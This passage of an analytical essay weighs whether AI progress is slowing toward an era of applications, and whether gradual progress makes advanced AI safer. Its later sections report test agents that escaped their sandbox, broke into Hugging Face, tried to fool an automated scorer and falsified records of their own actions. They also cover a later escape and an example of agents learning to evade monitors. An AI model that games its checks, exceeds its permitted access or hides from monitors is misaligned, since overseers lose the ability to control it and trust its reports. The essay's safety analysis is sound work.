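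Benchmark scores can also flatten while models are still improving. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A developer that keeps its best models to itself also makes progress look slower than it is. A flat index would therefore be convincing only if scores on newer, harder tests were flat too, and if outside evaluators found that the laboratories had no unreleased models that were much better.

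### Chips and staff

In an application era, computing power should move from training new models to running existing ones. Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough check of this at one company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combines figures from the filing with the publication's own estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
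|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first period and 27 percent in the second. By this measure, the company was moving away from an application era, even as its sales rose fourteenfold.

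The split is not clear-cut. If an Anthropic employee asks Claude to fix the company's billing software, the cost counts as research or internal use, though Claude is doing ordinary office work. Serving also gets cheaper. If a new model needs 40 percent less computation per task, the same spending covers two thirds more tasks. And because Anthropic has less computing power than its customers want to use, its spending on serving them understates demand.

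It is easier to track where AI companies' staff work than how the companies use their chips. *Foundation Models Plateau, Applications Take Off* predicts that by 2027 more senior executives at top AI companies will have a background in products than in research. Anyone will be able to check this, but executives' backgrounds don't show how companies use their chips. Staff can also leave model development without moving to applications. For example, Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical employees to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making AI do what people intend), according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

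### New models and redesigned work

To find out whether firms gain more from better models or from reorganising, a researcher could assign similar offices at random to last year's model or this year's, and to the old way of working or a new one. The results might look like this hypothetical case.

| Invoices processed per hour | Old way of working | Redesigned work |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 100 | 140 |
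| This year's model | 115 | 175 |

Redesigning the work adds 40 invoices by itself, and the new model adds 15 by itself. Doing both adds 75, which is 20 more than the separate gains combined. Those 20 depend on both changes, so nobody can credit them to either one alone. Still, similar results in most industries would be good evidence for an application era.

Surveys can't separate the effects as well. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. But outside the 6 percent of the sample that McKinsey counts as high performers, only about a quarter reported redesigning workflows around AI. Even if the firms that redesigned their work earn more, the cause may be better managers rather than the redesign.

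Spending by existing customers has the same problem. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026. During that year, they got better models and had time to find more uses for them.

Customers might also stop paying extra for the newest model, so that a release hardly changed a developer's sales. OpenAI's sales reportedly stalled after the disappointing GPT-6.2, which suggests that customers still care about improvement. The newest model's share of tokens can understate how much customers spend on it. Suppose a firm sends 90 percent of its tokens to a small model at $1 per million and 10 percent to the newest model at $20 per million. The newest model then accounts for 69 percent of the firm's spending.

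### If model improvement stopped today

If every developer stopped improving its models tomorrow but kept selling them, use would still grow, because existing models could already do useful things that nobody yet uses them for. This gap is called a capability overhang. McKinsey estimates that available technology could in theory automate more than half of current working hours in the United States, Europe and Latin America. The practical overhang is smaller, because automating a task that technology can do wouldn't always save a firm money.

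A toy model shows how much growth might survive. Say that AI could do 20 percent of office work today but does only 2 percent, and that each year firms close 15 percent of the gap between what it could do and what it does:

use next year = use this year + 0.15 × (potential use − use this year)

If the models are frozen, potential use stays at 20 percent. If they keep improving, suppose it rises by 12 percentage points a year.

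| Years from now | Use with frozen models | Use with improving models | Share of growth that survives a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 8.8% | 74% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 27.5% | 39% |

Firms will spend the next year or two mostly catching up with models that already exist. Anyone who looks only that far ahead will see what looks like an application era and conclude that better models hardly matter. Over five years, the same world looks like an iteration era.

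Even with faster adoption, most of the five-year growth is lost if models are frozen. If firms close 40 percent of the gap each year, they use up most of the overhang, and only 34 percent of the growth remains. The pace of model improvement matters much more. If potential use would have risen by only 2 points a year without the freeze, 79 percent of the growth remains.

A large overhang is a poor sign of an application era, because it may mean only that models are improving faster than firms can adopt them. In this example, if models keep improving, use rises almost fourteenfold in five years, but the overhang still grows from 18 percentage points to more than 52 because potential use reaches 80 percent.

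A real freeze would also change how people behave. Managers who were waiting for the next model would have less reason to delay reorganising, and chips would keep getting cheaper, so use might grow faster than in the toy model. But investors who had funded data centres in the hope of better models might withdraw, leaving less computing power for everyone.

### Shortages of power, chips, data and money

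A shortage could cause an application era by making the next model too hard to build. The obstacles have changed over time, according to McKinsey. In 2023, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC couldn't package enough of Nvidia's chips with memory, and buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for a server. By October 2025, Microsoft had chips it couldn't use because it lacked data centres with power. A typical new American power plant now starts operating about five years after its developer requests a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion. That was as many projects as in all of 2025.

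Progress could continue despite shortages like these. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, if computing power stopped growing, better algorithms would still raise the best score on Epoch's index by about 7 points a year, half the recent pace. The estimate may be too high, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

A chip shortage also limits service to customers, because the same chips can train models and run them. A shortage leads to an application era only if developers cut training before service, which Anthropic hasn't done. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers, and they wanted more than it could supply. It still spent at least $2.50 on training, research and internal use for every dollar it spent serving them. Apparently it expected better models to be worth more than the sales it was giving up.

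Money may run short before chips do. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for the third quarter. About $5 billion of computing came from short-term agreements, which cost much more than long-term ones. Revenue per dollar of computing was about $1.72, down from $2.08 in the previous quarter but still far above $0.40 in early 2025.

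Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, and it can't easily leave most of the large agreements. If sales fell, it would have spare chips and might train more for a time rather than less. It could more easily leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is worth up to $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel that agreement on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic cancelled without replacing the chips, that would be early evidence that it had scaled back its plans.

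A shortage of data would probably affect some kinds of work before others. Negotiation leaves few records, so it could enter an application era while programming stays in an iteration era for years longer, because developers can keep making programming tasks for models to practice on.

### Diminishing returns

If scores rise with the logarithm of training, as Amodei reports, then returns have been diminishing all along, and progress has stayed steady because developers keep multiplying the amount of training. If methods don't change, a developer that increases training tenfold each year gets the same gain every year. That gain takes 2.1 years if training triples each year, and 5.7 years if it grows by 50% each year. Diminishing returns would therefore cause a gradual shift from iteration to application, as developers took longer to afford each tenfold increase.

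Poor returns from one method don't always slow the field. *Foundation Models Plateau, Applications Take Off* recounts how OpenAI spent the second half of 2024 on Orion, a model it had meant to call GPT-5. Orion was only slightly better than its predecessor, so OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But Epoch's index rose faster in this period than before, as reasoning models arrived. For an application era to begin, the gains from these newer methods would have to run out too.

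### Slowing down on purpose

Developers or governments could also slow model improvement deliberately. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed doing this in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

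Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor. Diario TI reports that he suggests waiting 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency requires it, before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. Work on safety would be exempt.

Suppose a company would normally finish a new model every four months, and each wait delays the next model by its full length. A 60-day wait would slow progress to about 67 percent of its normal pace, and a 90-day wait to about 57 percent. Epoch's index would then still rise by about 8 points a year. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. So this rule would favour application a little but probably wouldn't end an iteration era. It wouldn't by itself keep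 a new model from customers, who might be using it before the developer could use it for research.

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI could reach the dangerous level in six more generations of Claude, and the waits would then total only 84 days.

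Another of Amodei's principles could have a much larger effect. It would have regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He gives no values for these thresholds. If safety research stalled, the law could create an application era, because models might stay just below a threshold for years while firms kept finding uses for them. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

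A slowdown also has to cover several companies and countries, or those left out will catch up and carry on. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September proposal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But President Trump refused, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concluded that a coordinated slowdown would not happen.

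Verifying one would also be difficult. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that evaluators haven't received the full access they were promised, partly because laboratories want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but a delay of that length at one company would be hard to see in any measure of the whole field.

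### Why iteration might continue

Revenue from successful applications pays for more training. In the April–June quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). After paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, the company kept an estimated 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, up from 2 cents. That left nearly $11 billion, of which it spent $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Staff and other costs were slightly more than the remainder, so the company made a small operating loss.

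So use can grow without slowing model improvement. Iteration would give way to application only if developers stopped putting this money into new models, or if spending it no longer made the models much better. The first is unlikely because a company that stopped training new models would soon be selling a worse product than its competitors.

AI may also make its own improvement cheaper. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI. Epoch's figures only slightly support that claim, since GPT-6 Astra scored two points above the earlier trend. Amodei can see unreleased models that Epoch can't test, but he runs a company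 that benefits if investors believe him.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either development would be strong evidence against an application era at the laboratories, though many firms elsewhere might still be getting most of their gains from older models.

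### Forecasts

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. If he is right and use keeps rising, that would be evidence for a handover to an era of application. If use slowed too, perhaps because customers had been waiting for better models, it would look more like a slump.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brings forward its forecasts of when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

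Both forecasters now think time horizons are doubling faster, every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 for Lifland, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks such an AI needs, measured at an 80 percent success rate, from three years of human work to one. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He made it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so part of the shift reflects his judgement rather than measured progress. If the forecast came true, it would be evidence against a handover from iteration to application, because AI would be doing much of the work of building its successors. The forecast would fail if time horizons grew more slowly than they have recently, or if long programming projects proved harder than the trend suggests.

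The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert puts AGI at 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) puts it at 2047. Both forecasts assume AGI arrives before 2100. They use a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

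AGI could arrive late with or without an application era first. Models could stall in 2028 and resume improving in the 2040s, or improve a little every year until 2050. AI researchers surveyed also expect full automation of labour to come decades after machines can do every task, which suggests a long period of application in between. But Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 between one survey and the next, so that estimate deserves little weight.

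Ord's forecast is the easiest to check soon. If the recent pace continues, the best score on Epoch's index will rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 181 a year later. If Ord is right, and "appreciable slowing" means half that pace, the score will reach about 174.

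## Would gradual progress make advanced AI safer?

If AI improved at half its recent pace, developers would have twice as long to find the faults in each model before a stronger one replaced it. Many people who worry about AI would welcome a slow takeoff for this reason. The French AI safety centre CeSIA argues in *Takeoff* that developers might get only one chance in a fast takeoff, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely before anyone had a fix ready.

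### Early failures

When progress is gradual, weaker systems should fail first, while the damage is still small. If an AI system marks a company's overdue invoices as paid without paying them, an accountant can find the false entries and the developer can train the next version differently. The same fault in the first AI system to run a national payment network could do enormous harm.

OpenAI calls its version of this idea iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI says its safety work "starts with measuring and mitigating the safety problems we see today" in coding agents.

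Learning from weaker systems works only if stronger ones have similar faults. CeSIA expects tests on weaker systems to be a better guide to stronger ones when progress is continuous. This is plausible for faults that simply get bigger, but less so for Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it is certain it can hide what it is doing.

Corrections can also make faults harder to see. Suppose agents try to cheat 100 times a week and monitors catch 90 of the attempts. The developer trains the agents not to cheat, and the monitors then catch nine a week. The developer can't tell from that number whether the agents now try only ten times a week and the monitors still catch 90 percent, or the agents still try 100 times but have learned to avoid the monitors, which now catch 9 percent. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that nobody can assume safety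 will keep pace.

### Time to correct faults

Gradual progress can still be too quick for the people who have to respond to it. If noticing, understanding and repairing a fault takes six months, a three-year takeoff (Davidson's median) leaves time for six rounds of correction, but a government that needs two years to pass a law could pass only one. A takeoff at the short end of Davidson's range would not leave time for even one round of correction. Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, institutions would have to do much of their preparation far faster, and it might still come too late.

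Competition can leave even less time. Suppose a company finds a fault with a one in ten chance of causing $10 billion of damage, or $1 billion in expected damage. Fixing it would delay a release by four weeks and cost $400 million in sales. The fix is worth making overall, but if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, its own expected loss is $200 million, so it makes more money by releasing the model with the fault.

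### Several developers and many users

A slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up with an early leader, so several developers would probably have comparable systems. No single company could then easily dominate the rest, and the world would not depend on one system behaving well. But as CeSIA notes, competing developers may feel pressure to release models quickly and cut corners, and agreeing on rules might be easier with only one developer to persuade.

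Whether gradual progress makes advanced AI safer depends a lot on how similar the systems are. If most of them share a basic design, a fix that works for one may work for the others, but a flaw in that design affects them all. CeSIA compares this to farmers who all plant the same crop.

Wide use of AI gives governments and the public experience with it before the strongest systems exist, but it also makes people depend on AI. A hospital testing an AI scheduler on one ward can switch it off as soon as staff find a fault. If the scheduler has arranged every operation for five years and nobody remembers how to do the job by hand, the hospital may have to keep using the faulty scheduler until it is fixed.

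More users also means more people who might misuse a model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that attackers may deliberately use the abilities that OpenAI's agents had shown by accident, and that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon have the same abilities. Restricting the release of such models helps only until someone else offers a similar one.

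### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had left off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. The agents responsible ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

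Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Among the test's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

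Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. A repair that only hid the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main motive. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer checked how they had got their answers.

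OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI makes repairs and restarts its tests |
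| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert, and staff connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said its security team had also discovered the activity internally, but it later said this discovery came only after Hugging Face had gone public. By then Hugging Face was already using open-source models to help reconstruct the attack, so widely available AI helped the defenders too.

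Smaller failures of the same kind came about six weeks before the break-in, as defenders of gradual progress would expect, but OpenAI didn't correct them in time. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the unauthorised messages, or didn't understand their importance. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

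Iterative deployment had also produced protections for OpenAI's customers, but OpenAI had not applied all of them to its own research. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. They did not tamper with their written reasoning, and investigators relied largely on it to work out why the agents acted as they did. A future system that also disguised its reasoning would be much harder to learn from.

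### The pauses in August

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

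OpenAI paused training partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found that Astra, which played no part in the attack, might have critical hacking abilities. Its own policy required a pause in that case. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company describes the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

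The new safeguards use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as the work it monitors. A company whose computing power triples every year needs about two months to add that much. A two-month delay is substantial in a close race but small compared with a delay of several years.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

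But in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public. Competition evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing, but we can't tell whether it would have paused for longer without a rival.

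Some critics argue that pauses make later progress less gradual, because chips pile up while training stops and developers then use them all at once. If a company's computing power triples every year, it grows only about 4 percent in two weeks, so a pause that short can't cause much of a jump. CeSIA adds that chipmakers might produce fewer chips during a long pause, and that safety research could continue.

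On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published the 91-page analysis by Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They didn't assess OpenAI's planned repairs.

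### Another escape in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California alleges OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before staff stepped in. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

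Detection had clearly improved. In July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. If California's account is right, the ability to stop the agents had improved less.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, this time in training its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

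OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It counts the pause as 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), while California counts five (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026). Most of the difference seems to come from whether the count starts with the escape or the announcement.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found further ways out, which the company says it closed. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI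 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI has been searching its old records, so a growing list of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that its agents are getting worse. It does mean that nobody learned anything from many of the early failures at the time.

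The July case therefore supports the claim that gradual progress gives developers chances to correct faults. It is much weaker evidence that they will do so before the faults cause harm. OpenAI made its largest changes only after its agents had attacked another company, and an agent escaped again about a month after OpenAI announced those changes. The delay was tolerable partly because the models were still limited. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking tests.

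About 12 weeks passed between the first warnings in late May and the August announcement. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 60 percent in 12 weeks. If they doubled every month, they would grow nearly sevenfold, and OpenAI would have been designing safeguards for models far weaker than the ones it had by August.

Governments took longer. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states' demand for more information. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times but had made only 27 cases public, and argues that outsiders shouldn't bear the cost of containing such attacks. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety, according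 to Inc. Russia.

### Slow growth in ability and slow spread

OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the break-in only for research, so it had not spread through the economy. Slower adoption of AI by hospitals and banks would not have made Hugging Face any safer. Slow economic spread limits how much people depend on AI and how many can misuse it, but it doesn't slow the development of models inside a laboratory.

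Slower progress makes faults easier to find and correct, because it leaves more time between one model and a much stronger one. It helps most if people start using each model soon after its release. Suppose a developer builds a new generation every year and customers adopt it within months. By the time the fifth generation arrives, courts have heard cases about the fourth, insurers know what its mistakes cost, and the developer has received thousands of complaints.

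If models improve much faster and customers don't adopt them any sooner, this experience will always be out of date, as with the insurer that takes a year to install each model. A regulator could accidentally cause this by slowing the use of AI in hospitals and banks but not research in laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if AI research started to accelerate by itself. The public would see the economy changing slowly and might reasonably conclude there was plenty of time.

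Outsiders would then have to learn about the strongest systems from the laboratories, because Sarma and colleagues say guesses from indirect signs would be "far less reliable". In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold some material. The August investigation had a similar limit, which excluded the warnings of late May.
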